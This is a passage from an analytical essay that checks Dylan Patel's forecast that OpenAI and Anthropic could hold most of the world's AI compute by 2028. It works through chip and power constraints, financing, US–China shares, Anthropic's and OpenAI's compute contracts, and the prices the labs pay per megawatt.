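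The suppliers also remember that after the pandemic, chip buyers ordered the same parts twice to be sure of getting them. Manufacturers expanded to meet the inflated orders and lost money. More than 20 significant companies made computer memory in the 1990s, and repeated gluts have reduced them to three. A glut could happen again. Li and Bye estimate that the chips made over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of the most capable AI agents, and they aren't sure there will be enough paying work for them.

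The disagreement about incentives hardly matters for 2028, because a new fab takes too long to build. It matters much more for how fast compute can grow around 2030.

### Power, grids and local opposition

Electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. CNAS reports that Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that chips had become the tighter constraint. TSMC's chief executive also said the limit was wafers, not power. The two limits affect each other, because a company that doesn't expect to have power won't order chips, and chipmakers then have less reason to expand.

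Builders have to order power equipment well before the chips arrive. Patel says they pay for a year's buildings one year ahead and buy the turbines for its power plants two years ahead, so they have to buy the turbines for the 70 GW of 2028 in 2026. Turbines are already so scarce that some people buy them only to resell them at a profit. Data centers take less time to build than fabs. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest have gone from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site that breaks ground at the end of 2026 could still be running by the end of 2028.

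Adding 70 GW in 2028 would require many new sites, though. Anthropic and Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power capacity, and the world would need about 64 more of that size. Larger sites would reduce the number, and Epoch AI found that the power capacity of the largest single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. But a larger site needs a larger grid connection, which makes places that already have one valuable. The *Europe 2031* forecast mentions disused industrial areas in countries such as Germany and Poland, some with gigawatt-scale connections.

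Local politics could keep some data centers from being built at all. Patel said New York was banning them, Texas was holding moratoriums and Ohio was trying to make developers pay the property taxes of everyone within a certain distance. He expects such measures to reduce supply and raise costs. They matter for the world total because he estimates that about 70 percent of new capacity is in the United States. If that share held in 2028, American communities would have to accept 49 GW of new capacity that year, or about 45 sites the size of New Carlisle.

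Developers facing local restrictions can move to another state or country, but that takes time. *Europe 2031* forecasts that Europe will have only about 2 GW of AI data centers by the end of 2026. It also lists almost 24 GW of very large projects in countries outside the United States, Europe and China, including 5 GW in the United Arab Emirates, but these are announcements and some may never be built. Local restrictions are more likely to delay capacity than to shift it elsewhere by 2028.

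### Paying for it

Patel estimates the industry's capital spending at a little over $1 trillion in 2026. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together planned almost $700 billion of capital spending, most of it for AI. Patel expects the industry to spend about $2 trillion in 2027 and $3 trillion to $4 trillion in 2028, with the 2028 figure including buildings, power and the supply chain.

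Patel's figure of 30 GW for 2026 is possible but probably slightly high, judging by both spending and chip sales. By his figures, computing equipment alone costs $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, so 30 GW would cost $1.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion. That is more than his total spending figure for the year, which also has to cover buildings and power plants. At those prices, a trillion dollars would buy only 20 to 25 GW. New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's cheaper Trainium2 chips, cost about $35 billion, or $32 billion per gigawatt, and at that price a trillion dollars would buy 31 GW.

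Some of the increase in spending also buys no extra compute. Epoch AI noted that Microsoft's plan for $190 billion of capital spending includes about $25 billion for higher component prices. Memory is the main reason, and its share of AI chip designers' component spending rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025.

Until recently, the big cloud companies could pay for construction out of their profits. In June 2026, Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five largest was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Beyond that point, they have to fund growth from savings, borrowing or new investors. Patel's firm models about $11 trillion of capital spending from 2024 to 2029, with companies funding about $6 trillion from cash and borrowing about $5 trillion.

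Borrowing that much could push up interest rates. Patel said Meta had recently borrowed at 5 to 6 percent and guessed it would pay 8, because the returns on compute are so high. An extra 2.5 percentage points on $5 trillion would cost $125 billion a year. AI companies might accept that, but governments, banks and ordinary businesses would face higher rates too. Patel thinks their resistance could slow construction.

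A credit squeeze would hurt some builders more than others. According to Patel, a typical data center company signs a customer first and then borrows against the contract, while Meta and SpaceX can build before they have a customer. Because builders pay for power and buildings far ahead, a squeeze in 2027 would mostly reduce the compute added in 2028 and later.

### The United States, China and everyone else

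Bogaart and colleagues report from customs and production data that about 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including chips that China makes itself. China's share is 5 percent in Epoch AI's data on chip owners, which leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Adding the central estimate would raise China's share in Epoch AI's data to between 8 and 9 percent.

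China's share also depends on the unit. The *Europe 2031* forecast puts it at 11.5 percent of the world's AI compute when measured in gigawatts but about 5 percent in H100 equivalents (H100e), because Chinese chips do less computation per watt. China's largest sites are also smaller than the largest American ones. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

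Patel estimates that China accounted for 30 to 35 percent of the compute the world added in 2022, before American export controls on advanced chips, and that it now accounts for less than 10 percent of additions. He says China still relies mostly on smuggled chips, processors that TSMC made for companies it didn't know were connected to Huawei, and Samsung memory. He expects new Chinese fabs to raise output in 2027 and especially in 2028, but still expects China to have 30 GW or less in total by then, out of more than 200 GW worldwide.

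Export controls also affect who gets chips elsewhere, because TSMC's capacity is limited. When uncertainty over American rules stalled H200 sales to China in March 2026, Nvidia moved that TSMC capacity to Rubin chips, which customers including OpenAI and Google were waiting for.

China could have a much larger effect from 2029. Patel said it could reasonably add 50 GW that year, though he expects the whole world to add only 90 to 100 GW. If both figures were right, everyone outside China would add 40 to 50 GW, less than the 60 GW or more they add in 2028. It seems more likely that his world total leaves out some of China's 50 GW. Either way, OpenAI and Anthropic are unlikely to rent data centers in China, so if they narrowly missed a majority in 2028, a large part of the next year's new compute would be unavailable to them.

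### If the world adds more or less than Patel expects

A mistake in the world total changes the labs' share even if their plans stay the same. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic have 34.8 GW at the end of 2027, as in the worked example, and their contracts add another 35 GW in 2028. The table varies only what the world adds that year and keeps everything else at Patel's figures. Shares are calculated from watts.

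| World additions in 2028 | Labs' share of all compute with 35 GW more | What the labs would need to add for half |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GW | 47% | 40 GW (80% of additions) |
| 70 GW | 41% | 50 GW (72%) |
| 80 GW | 39% | 55 GW (69%) |
| 96 GW | 36% | 63 GW (66%) |

If additions kept growing at the recent rate estimated by Epoch AI and reached 96 GW, the labs' share would be 5 points lower than with Patel's 70 GW. A shortage would raise their share, but only if they still received everything in their contracts. If the shortage cut every buyer's deliveries by the same percentage, the labs would get 25 of the 50 GW and end the year with 40 percent.

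Scarcity also raises prices, which favors whoever can pay most. Phone makers are already losing N3 wafers to AI companies, and university researchers are even less able to compete. CNAS calculates that private companies will invest about $23,000 in AI in 2026 for every dollar the US government gives to its program for sharing compute with researchers.

But the highest bidder doesn't always win, because long contracts tie up much of the production of memory and processors. TSMC reserves capacity for reliable customers such as Apple, even when others would pay more. Google reportedly missed its 2026 production target because it hadn't secured enough manufacturing capacity in time. In a shortage, the labs would therefore depend heavily on what they and their cloud suppliers had reserved beforehand.

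## How much of the new compute the labs have secured

Patel said he based his estimate of OpenAI and Anthropic's share of new compute in 2027 on contracts the two labs had already signed, so his forecast can be checked directly against their contracts and plans. The public contracts and plans give the two labs a little under a quarter of the compute added in each of 2026 and 2027. Patel expects them to get about 30 percent in 2026 and 40 to 50 percent in 2027.

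### Capacity by year

| End of year | Anthropic (GW) | OpenAI (GW) | Together (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not known | 0.2 | |
| 2024 | not known | 0.6 | |
| 2025 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| 2026 | about 5 | 5–6 | about 10.5 |
| 2027 | about 9.5 | about 12 | about 21.5 |
| 2028 | over 15 | about 17 (interpolated) | about 32 |

OpenAI disclosed its figures for 2023 to 2025. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI cites outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW for each lab, which fits Patel's statement that both would finish the year above 5 GW. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 was "low double-digit" gigawatts. Epoch AI uses 12 GW as an example, which would mean growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from threefold a year in 2024 and 2025. For 2028, the table uses 17 GW, which is interpolated between that 12 GW and OpenAI's target of 30 GW by 2030. A steady growth rate would give 16 GW, and equal yearly increases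 would give 18 GW.

Anthropic's figures from 2026 onwards come from press reports and are less certain, but other evidence roughly supports the first and last of them. The outside forecasts for 2026 start at the same 5 GW, and Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026), a study of Anthropic's electricity use, puts the company's contracts at 15 GW as of October 2026.

The path requires Anthropic to add about 3.6 GW in 2026, and the best-known deals cover only part of that. Amazon aimed to bring 1 GW of Trainium capacity online for Anthropic during the year. SpaceX's first Memphis data center provides about 0.4 GW, and Anthropic also rents part of the second. The rest has to come from Google's TPUs and smaller suppliers such as CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia chips.

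### Patel's shares against the plans

Dividing each year's increase by Patel's own figures for the world gives the labs' share of additions:

| Year | Labs add (GW) | World adds (GW) | Labs' share of additions | Patel's share | Labs' share of all GW at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 7.2 | 30 | 24% | about 30% | 21% |
| 2027 | 11.0 | 50 | 22% | 40–50% | 21.5% |
| 2028 | 10.5 | 70 | 15% | no lower than in 2027 | 19% |

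The gap for 2026 is small. If each lab ended the year with 6 GW, they would have taken 29 percent of the additions. The gap for 2027 is much bigger. To take even 40 percent of that year's 50 GW, the labs would need a combined 30.5 GW by the end of 2027, or just over 15 GW each. Anthropic doesn't expect to have that much until the end of 2028. If OpenAI's "low double-digit" meant 15 GW instead of 12, the labs' share of the 2027 additions would still be only 28 percent.

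These shares also don't rise over time, though Patel's forecast requires them to. Epoch AI estimates that the two labs took about 22 percent of the compute that came into operation in 2025. On the public plans, their share of new compute would stay near that level for two years and then fall below it. Better chips wouldn't raise their share of the total under those plans. If chips improved 1.4 times a year, the two labs would have 18 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2028, slightly less than their 19 percent share measured in watts.

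If the labs started 2028 with 21.5 GW instead of the 34.8 GW in the worked example, they would need 91 percent of that year's additions in watts to reach a majority, up from 72 percent. With gains of 1.4 times a year, they would need 73 percent, up from 60 percent.

Better Data Center Project cites analysts who expect Anthropic to secure 30 GW by 2030, the same as OpenAI's target for that year. Even their combined 60 GW would be less than the 85 GW that would make up half of the world's capacity at the end of 2028, on Patel's figures.

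Different definitions might explain some of the gap. The labs' figures most likely cover only computing equipment, while Patel's world totals may also include cooling. If they do, only about 21 of the 30 GW added in 2026 go to computing equipment. Counting only computing equipment on both sides would raise the labs' share of the additions to 34 percent in 2026 and 31 percent in 2027. That would fully account for Patel's figure for 2026 and close about half the gap to the bottom of his range for 2027, but the labs' share in 2028 would still be only 21 percent. This explanation also requires Patel to have mixed the two definitions in his own calculation, which is possible in a conversation but not something to assume.

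### What Anthropic has signed

The 10 November 2026 version of Anthropic's prospectus lists $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, most of them for compute, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of this in the 12 months after September 2026 and expects to incur $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls between 2031 and 2045, so about half of the total comes too late to affect the forecast for 2028.

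The table below lists some of the main deals. The minimum payments to the three cloud companies come from Sean's account of the filing, and the Broadcom dates come from the investment firm inter.capital. The AMD deal comes from Vested Finance's *Anthropic is spending billions to make sure AI demand never runs out*, a weaker source than the others. The SpaceX terms come from Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the filing, in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026).

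| Supplier | Size | Terms and timing |
|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | owed even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, but paid only as Google delivers it |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion, for up to 5 GW | same payment terms |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | same payment terms |
| Broadcom (Google TPUs) | about 3.5 GW | deliveries from 2027 through 2031 |
| AMD | up to 2 GW | deliveries begin in 2027 |
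| SpaceX | about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 90 days' notice, possible from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

Adding up the gigawatts in such a list overstates what Anthropic will have in 2028, because "up to" figures are maximums and some deliveries run past that year. Broadcom's 3.5 GW would come to only 1.4 GW by the end of 2028 if deliveries were spread evenly over the five years. Anthropic described its Amazon agreement as a commitment of more than $100 billion over ten years, with large amounts of Trainium3 due in late 2026. The agreement also covers Trainium4, the next generation.

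The payments due give a better idea of the timing. By Patel's figures, renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so the $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 would pay for an average of 4.7 to 7.1 GW. The contracts match the reported path well in the near term, since that path would give Anthropic about 6 GW halfway through that year.

They agree less well after that. The other $381 billion due before the end of 2030 is spread over 39 months, or about $117 billion a year, which would rent 8 to 12 GW. If Anthropic reached 15 GW at the end of 2028 and then stopped growing, it would use an average of nearly 14 GW over those 39 months. Perhaps it pays less than Patel's range for TPUs and Trainium, which are cheaper than Nvidia's chips. Otherwise, Anthropic has not yet firmly committed to pay for some of the 15 GW. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in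 Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments outside the stated total, which may make up some of the difference.

### Contracts that could end or slip

The SpaceX agreements are the easiest for Anthropic to lose. At full delivery they would cost about $37 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic's entire compute bill at its third-quarter rate. Even at $15 million per megawatt, the top of Patel's range, that would pay for about 2.5 GW. If SpaceX gave notice as early as it could, one agreement would end by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May.

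Much of the capacity that might replace SpaceX's arrives later. Cape Fear Advisors count $213.8 billion of arrangements that depend on another company's financing, buildings or approvals, or that someone has a right to terminate. Anthropic expects only $4.3 billion of this, or 2 percent, by the end of September 2027. So in mid-2027 Anthropic could have lost its short-term capacity and still be waiting for its long-term capacity. Losing 2.5 GW would lower the two labs' share of the 2027 additions by 5 percentage points, unless the other lab rented the same chips.

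Some of the planned capacity also has no known location. Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 of Anthropic's 15 GW to particular sites, which it expects to be running in 2028. The remaining 5 to 9 GW may already have sites that Anthropic hasn't named, but some of it may be only a promise to supply capacity somewhere. If none of that remainder were ready by the end of 2028, the two labs would have 23 to 27 GW, or 13 to 16 percent of the world's total.

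The named sites are further along than a signed contract alone would suggest. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced the financing of five data centers with 1.43 GW of computing capacity, which the cloud company Fluidstack is leasing for Anthropic. The developers borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began. Lenders agreed because Google promised to cover part of their losses if Fluidstack stopped paying rent. At the Lake Mariner site, for instance, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease.

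Anthropic's TPUs have a similar arrangement. Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of them, and Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of that debt. The lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, with about $24 billion due by summer 2027. In November, Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that Broadcom was supporting a larger sum.

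The chips also seem to be available. Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A gigawatt of TPUv7s is about 1.3 million H100e, so one quarter's shipments would be more than enough for the gigawatt, though Google keeps many of the chips for itself.

Anthropic could also come to regret its contracts. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while its own commitments are fixed. Chief executive Dario Amodei has said the company plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts so that it can still pay if demand disappoints. A company that plans this way will tend to sign for less capacity than it ends up wanting.

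### What is known about OpenAI's contracts

In September 2026, OpenAI had promised to spend more than Anthropic. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race*, put OpenAI's total at $750 billion and Anthropic's at $517 billion. Two months later, Anthropic's filing listed $900.9 billion of commitments. The news outlet The Information had reached the $517 billion figure by counting deals Anthropic signed over 11 months, and Better Data Center Project's figure of 15 GW for Anthropic relies on the same report. If OpenAI gets as much capacity per dollar, its $750 billion would buy about 22 GW.

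That's a rough conversion, because contracts differ in length and OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips, which cost more. It also doesn't account for when the capacity will arrive. A total of 22 GW would be enough for the 17 GW listed for the end of 2028 in the capacity table, but OpenAI would need more contracts to meet its 30 GW target for 2030.

OpenAI's suppliers include Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and it added Google in 2025 and Amazon in February 2026. Much less is known about its minimum payments, delivery dates and cancellation rights than about Anthropic's. OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027 dates from May 2026 or earlier, so its plans may have grown since. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* (taekim) reports that OpenAI presents its lead in compute as a selling point. This gives OpenAI a reason to make its plans look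 large, so the modest forecast is stronger evidence that its plans for 2027 were modest when it was made.

### Growth in spending and growth in capacity

Growth in spending on compute seems at first to support Patel's view. You's analysis found that Anthropic's spending grows about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that new compute worldwide has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

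These rates measure different things, though. A lab pays rent on all the chips it uses, including those it has had for years, so its spending follows its total capacity, while the worldwide rate covers only new chips sold each quarter. The labs' spending is better compared with the world's total compute, which grew about 2.6-fold in the latest year. The labs are still growing faster than that, but only if their spending is a good guide to their capacity.

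Anthropic's cost per megawatt appears to have risen during 2026. Its compute costs rose from around $3 billion in the first quarter to $9.9 billion in the third. If its capacity grew smoothly from 1.4 GW at the start of the year towards 5 GW at the end, it would have about doubled between the middle of the first quarter and the middle of the third, while spending more than tripled. The yearly cost of a megawatt would have gone from about $7 million to about $12 million.

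Short-term contracts explain at least part of the increase. TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026) reports that $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, which cost Anthropic far more than similar compute under its multi-year agreements. The filing doesn't give the two prices in a form that allows an exact correction, but Patel's range shows how much the difference can matter. At $10 million per megawatt a year, the $4.9 billion spent on long-term compute would rent 1.96 GW for the quarter. At $15 million, the other $5.0 billion would rent 1.33 GW, for a total of 3.3 GW. At the long-term price, the full $9.9 billion would rent almost 4 GW.

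This also hurt its profits. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Some of the fourfold growth in spending therefore happened because Anthropic had reserved too little compute and had to buy the rest at a high price.

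The same effect is weaker at OpenAI, which rents most of its compute on long contracts. Greg Brockman, its president, put OpenAI's 2026 compute spending at $50 billion in testimony, about three times as much as in 2025. If every megawatt had become 30 percent more expensive, roughly the rise in rental prices that Epoch AI reported in May, tripling its spending would increase its capacity only 2.3-fold. But the higher prices apply only to new contracts, so OpenAI's capacity probably grew more than that. The outside forecasts of 5 to 6 GW imply a 2.6- to 3.2-fold increase.

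Over longer periods, growth in spending can also understate growth in compute. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. The largest cloud companies increased their capital spending by about 70 percent in 2025, yet 2.7 times as much compute was installed that year as in 2024. When prices are stable or falling, a lab that quadruples its spending gets more than four times the compute. But rental prices were rising in 2026, so the spending figures are a poor reason to prefer Patel's shares to those implied by the labs' plans.

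### Could new contracts close the gap?

The public plans are best read as a minimum for what the labs want, because both are still signing contracts. An October draft of Anthropic's prospectus listed $111 billion for Google and $31 billion for Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic’s $750 Billion Compute Bill, SpaceX’s AI Profit*. The amended filing of 2 November raised these figures to $121.3 billion and $44.9 billion. The October draft also mentioned up to $150 billion of compute deals still under negotiation. Patel's firm follows the industry closely and may know of contracts that neither lab has announced.

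A lab can also get capacity quickly if someone else has already built it. Anthropic did this in the spring of 2026 with SpaceX's first Memphis data center, which would not have been on any list of Anthropic's contracts from the end of 2025.

At 15 GW per $517 billion, Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments would buy 26 GW. The payments run to 2045, but even on the generous assumption that all of this capacity and OpenAI's 22 GW arrive by the end of 2028, the two labs would have 48 GW. That is 28 percent of the world's 170 GW, well short of a majority.

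Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, have also described their TPU deal as the start of a program that could finance more than 20 GW for frontier labs through 2028. If OpenAI and Anthropic got 20 GW from it, and none of this overlapped with their existing contracts, they would have 68 GW, or 40 percent of the world's watts. If chips also improved by a factor of 1.4 each year and all the extra capacity came in 2028, they would have about 46 percent of the world's compute.

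Even this estimate, which counts some capacity that may never be built, gives the labs less than a majority. Based on their actual plans and that rate of improvement, the labs would have to add about 51 GW in 2028 to reach a majority, instead of 10.5 GW. Builders would need to order much of the power equipment for that capacity by the end of 2026, before they had a contract with either lab. Most of the additional 41 GW would therefore have to come from data centers that other companies are already planning, many of them for their own use.

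## Whether the labs can outbid everyone else for compute

To control most of the world's compute by the end of 2028, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rent tens of gigawatts that other companies plan to use themselves. Patel thinks they can get much of that capacity by paying more, because Anthropic has earned up to $50 million from a megawatt that costs $10 million to $15 million a year to rent.

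Market prices support the figure for rent. SemiAnalysis found one-year H100 contracts selling for $2.35 an hour in March 2026, which works out to about $14 million per megawatt. The $50 million figure is harder to interpret because it depends on which megawatts Patel counts.

### What a megawatt earns

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel described a lab that spends $10 on inference capacity, earns $50 from it and spends the profit on training. His $50 million is therefore best read as revenue per megawatt of inference capacity. He wasn't consistent, though, and also put the labs' current figure at $30 million to $40 million in one part of the interview and Anthropic's above $60 million in another.

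Anthropic's accounts give a rough check. Its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion is about $68 billion a year, and its capacity in the middle of that quarter was probably a little over 3 GW, so it earned about $22 million a year per megawatt. But only part of that compute served customers. Kahn reports that serving them cost $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, which is 27 percent of Anthropic's compute bill. If the same share of capacity served customers in the third quarter, each megawatt serving customers brought in about $80 million a year. If the share was 40 percent, as in Patel's breakdown, the figure would be $55 million.

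So $50 million per megawatt is a reasonable figure for inference, perhaps even a low one, but it's more than twice what Anthropic earns per megawatt across all its compute. The difference matters because a lab also pays rent on its research chips. Suppose a lab rents 100 MW, uses 40 MW for inference and earns $50 million from each of those 40. Its revenue is $2 billion, or $20 million for every megawatt it rents. Without outside money, it can't pay more than $20 million per megawatt on average, and it has salaries to pay too. If it moved 10 MW from inference to research, the limit would fall to $15 million.

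Patel expects the labs to give up revenue to put more compute into research, because he thinks their executives and boards care more about building better models than about paying dividends. Dwarkesh Patel wondered whether shareholders would accept this. If a lab had 20 GW and could earn $100 billion a year from each gigawatt, moving a tenth of its compute to research would cut its revenue by $200 billion a year.

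A lab can still pay far more than its average price for a few additional megawatts, as long as the rest of its compute stays cheap. How much it should pay depends on marginal revenue, the revenue that one more megawatt would bring in, which can be much lower than its average revenue per megawatt. If a lab sells 100 units of output at $10 each and has to cut its price to $9.50 to sell 110, its revenue rises from $1,000 to $1,045. The 10 additional units bring in only $4.50 each, because the existing customers pay the lower price too.

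During a shortage, the lab can sell new capacity at about the same price, because it goes to customers the lab would otherwise have turned away. There was probably such a shortage in mid-2026. Bogaart and colleagues summarized an Epoch AI analysis in which demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold.

Anthropic's quarterly results show how the average and the margin can diverge. The table combines figures from Cape Fear Advisors and Sacra, and the first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

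| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute cost | Revenue per dollar of compute | Added revenue per added dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 | |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | $3.14 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | $1.26 |

Each additional dollar of compute came with more than $3 of additional revenue in the second quarter and $1.26 in the third. The last column doesn't show how much of that revenue the added compute caused, since a better model can raise revenue without any new chips, and chips used for research may not bring in revenue for years. Patel thinks most of the compute Anthropic added over the summer went to research.

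But much of the drop came from the price of compute. If Anthropic had paid half as much for the $5.0 billion of short-term compute it bought in the third quarter, its compute bill would have risen by only $1.8 billion, and its revenue would have risen by $3 for each of those additional dollars. Anthropic outbid other customers for this capacity, but much of the gain went to the chips' owners.

### The SpaceX lease

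The best evidence of how much a lab will pay for compute is Anthropic's lease of data centers from SpaceX. On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, the first Memphis data center, which had more than 300 MW of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. By June the deal had grown to about 325,000 GPUs, some of them at Colossus 2, for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). The payments would total nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). But either company could end the lease on 90 days' notice after the first three months, so Anthropic had firmly committed to only a small part of that.

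Neither company has published a price per megawatt. If Colossus 1 draws 300 to 400 MW and the other 105,000 or so GPUs are GB200s, the lease covers 520 to 620 MW. At $15 billion a year, Anthropic would pay $24 million to $29 million per megawatt, about twice the usual price. Patel estimates that SpaceX could charge $25 million or more.

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month to rent computing power from October 2026 to June 2029, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026). Fortune (2026) puts the size at about 110,000 GPUs, so Google would pay about $8,400 a month per GPU, compared with $3,800 for Anthropic. If the chips are GB200s or GB300s, Google's price is $45 million to $48 million a year per megawatt. Patel's figure of $40 million would fit if he included power for cooling.

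Anthropic may not have negotiated a better price than Google. 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026) reports that most of the GPUs in the second phase of Colossus 2 are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Colossus 1 has older chips. If Anthropic paid Google's price for its 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2, they would account for $878 million of its monthly bill. That would leave $372 million for the 220,000 GPUs at Colossus 1, or $2.31 an hour each. An H100 cost $2.35 an hour on the open market in March. Anthropic may therefore have rented the old chips at about the market price and paid a large premium only for the new ones.

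SpaceX could charge so much for new chips because its data centers were already running. A typical developer has to sign a customer before it can borrow the money to build, so it can't hold out for a better offer. SpaceX had paid for its data centers itself, so it could wait, use the chips for its own models or take the highest bid. Patel puts the cost of the computing equipment at $40 million to $50 million per megawatt. At a price of $45 million per megawatt, SpaceX would recover that cost in about a year.

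A finished data center is also worth more to the tenant. A lab that pays $28 million a year for a megawatt it can use today, instead of $13 million a year for one that will be ready in a year, spends an extra $15 million a year on rent. If the lab can sell everything that megawatt produces, it earns $50 million or more during the year it would otherwise have waited. The premium makes sense for a year or two but not for a decade, and Anthropic plans to replace its short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity as that becomes available.

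SpaceX also wanted the short notice period. Elon Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. That claim gained support in September, when its finance chief announced another hosting deal with an unnamed customer, worth $1.11 billion a month from December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026).

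Anthropic meanwhile kept renting more compute from SpaceX. The maximum value of their agreements rose from about $45 billion in June to $84.5 billion in a draft filing that Reuters saw in September, and to $120.5 billion in October. The new monthly bill of about $3.1 billion would cover 1.3 to 1.5 GW at the original price per megawatt, but only about 0.8 GW at Google's price.

SpaceX hopes such prices will last. It expects its AI compute business to bring in $300 billion to $500 billion once it has 10 GW running, according to 凤凰网, which doesn't say over what period. If this is yearly revenue, SpaceX expects $30 million to $50 million per megawatt a year. If it is the total over a three-year contract, that falls to $10 million to $17 million.

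Few other companies can sell on these terms. Patel said that SpaceX, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon can build without a tenant, and that Meta and SpaceX are the ones hoarding compute. He expects most compute to cost less than $20 million per megawatt even at the end of 2027. So the SpaceX prices apply to the relatively small amount of capacity that is finished and available. The labs can afford those prices for that capacity, but they would have to buy far more to control most of the world's compute.

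### How high prices could go

The more compute the labs want, the more they have to pay per megawatt, because the remaining owners and customers have increasingly good alternatives to giving theirs up. Patel estimates that the labs could take 70 percent of the compute added in 2028 at a price of $25 million to $50 million per megawatt.

His own figures can be used to estimate the cost. To hold a majority in watts, the labs would have to add about 50 GW in 2028 to the 35 GW they would have by then. If they pay $12.5 million per megawatt each year for the 35 GW and $25 million for the added power, their compute costs $1.7 trillion a year. If the added power costs $50 million per megawatt, the total is $2.9 trillion.

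Spread over 85 GW, $1.7 trillion is $20 million per megawatt. A lab that uses 40 percent of its compute for inference would have to earn $50 million per megawatt of inference capacity, which is about what Anthropic already earns. At the lower price, then, the labs would need to earn as much per megawatt with 85 GW as Anthropic does now with a little over 3 GW.

Anthropic's revenue of $68 billion a year and the roughly $50 billion that The Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI add up to about $118 billion. To cover a bill of $1.7 trillion, the two labs would need 14 times as much revenue in about two years, or 3.8 times as much each year. To cover $2.9 trillion, they would need five times as much each year. Investors can cover some of the gap, and better chips would reduce it a little. If chips improved by a factor of 1.4 each year, the labs could reach a majority of the world's compute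 by adding 42 GW instead of 50, which would lower the $1.7 trillion bill to about $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic has grown faster than that so far. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 14 times what it was a year earlier. But its quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion in the third quarter, less than the $6.8 billion rise in the second, and Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

Patel is more optimistic. He thinks the labs' revenue could reach $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, "blended across the company". If that figure applied to all 21.5 GW in the labs' public plans, their annualized revenue would be $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion by then. That is hard to reconcile with his expectation that the labs will earn hundreds of billions in 2027, even allowing for rapid growth during the year. If the figure applied only to the 40 percent they use for inference,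 the total would be $600 billion to $690 billion.

The labs' share could keep growing as prices rise, and could even grow faster if higher prices drive out users who earn less than $25 million per megawatt. But higher prices also reduce the labs' profit. Dwarkesh Patel asked why compute should sell for $10 million if Anthropic can earn several times as much from it, and whether the price wouldn't eventually rise to nearly what the labs earn. Dylan Patel thought suppliers would raise their prices over time, memory makers quickly and TSMC slowly. The labs could then have most of the world's compute but make little profit from it, which would leave them less money of their own to spend on research chips.

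### Owners with other uses for their chips

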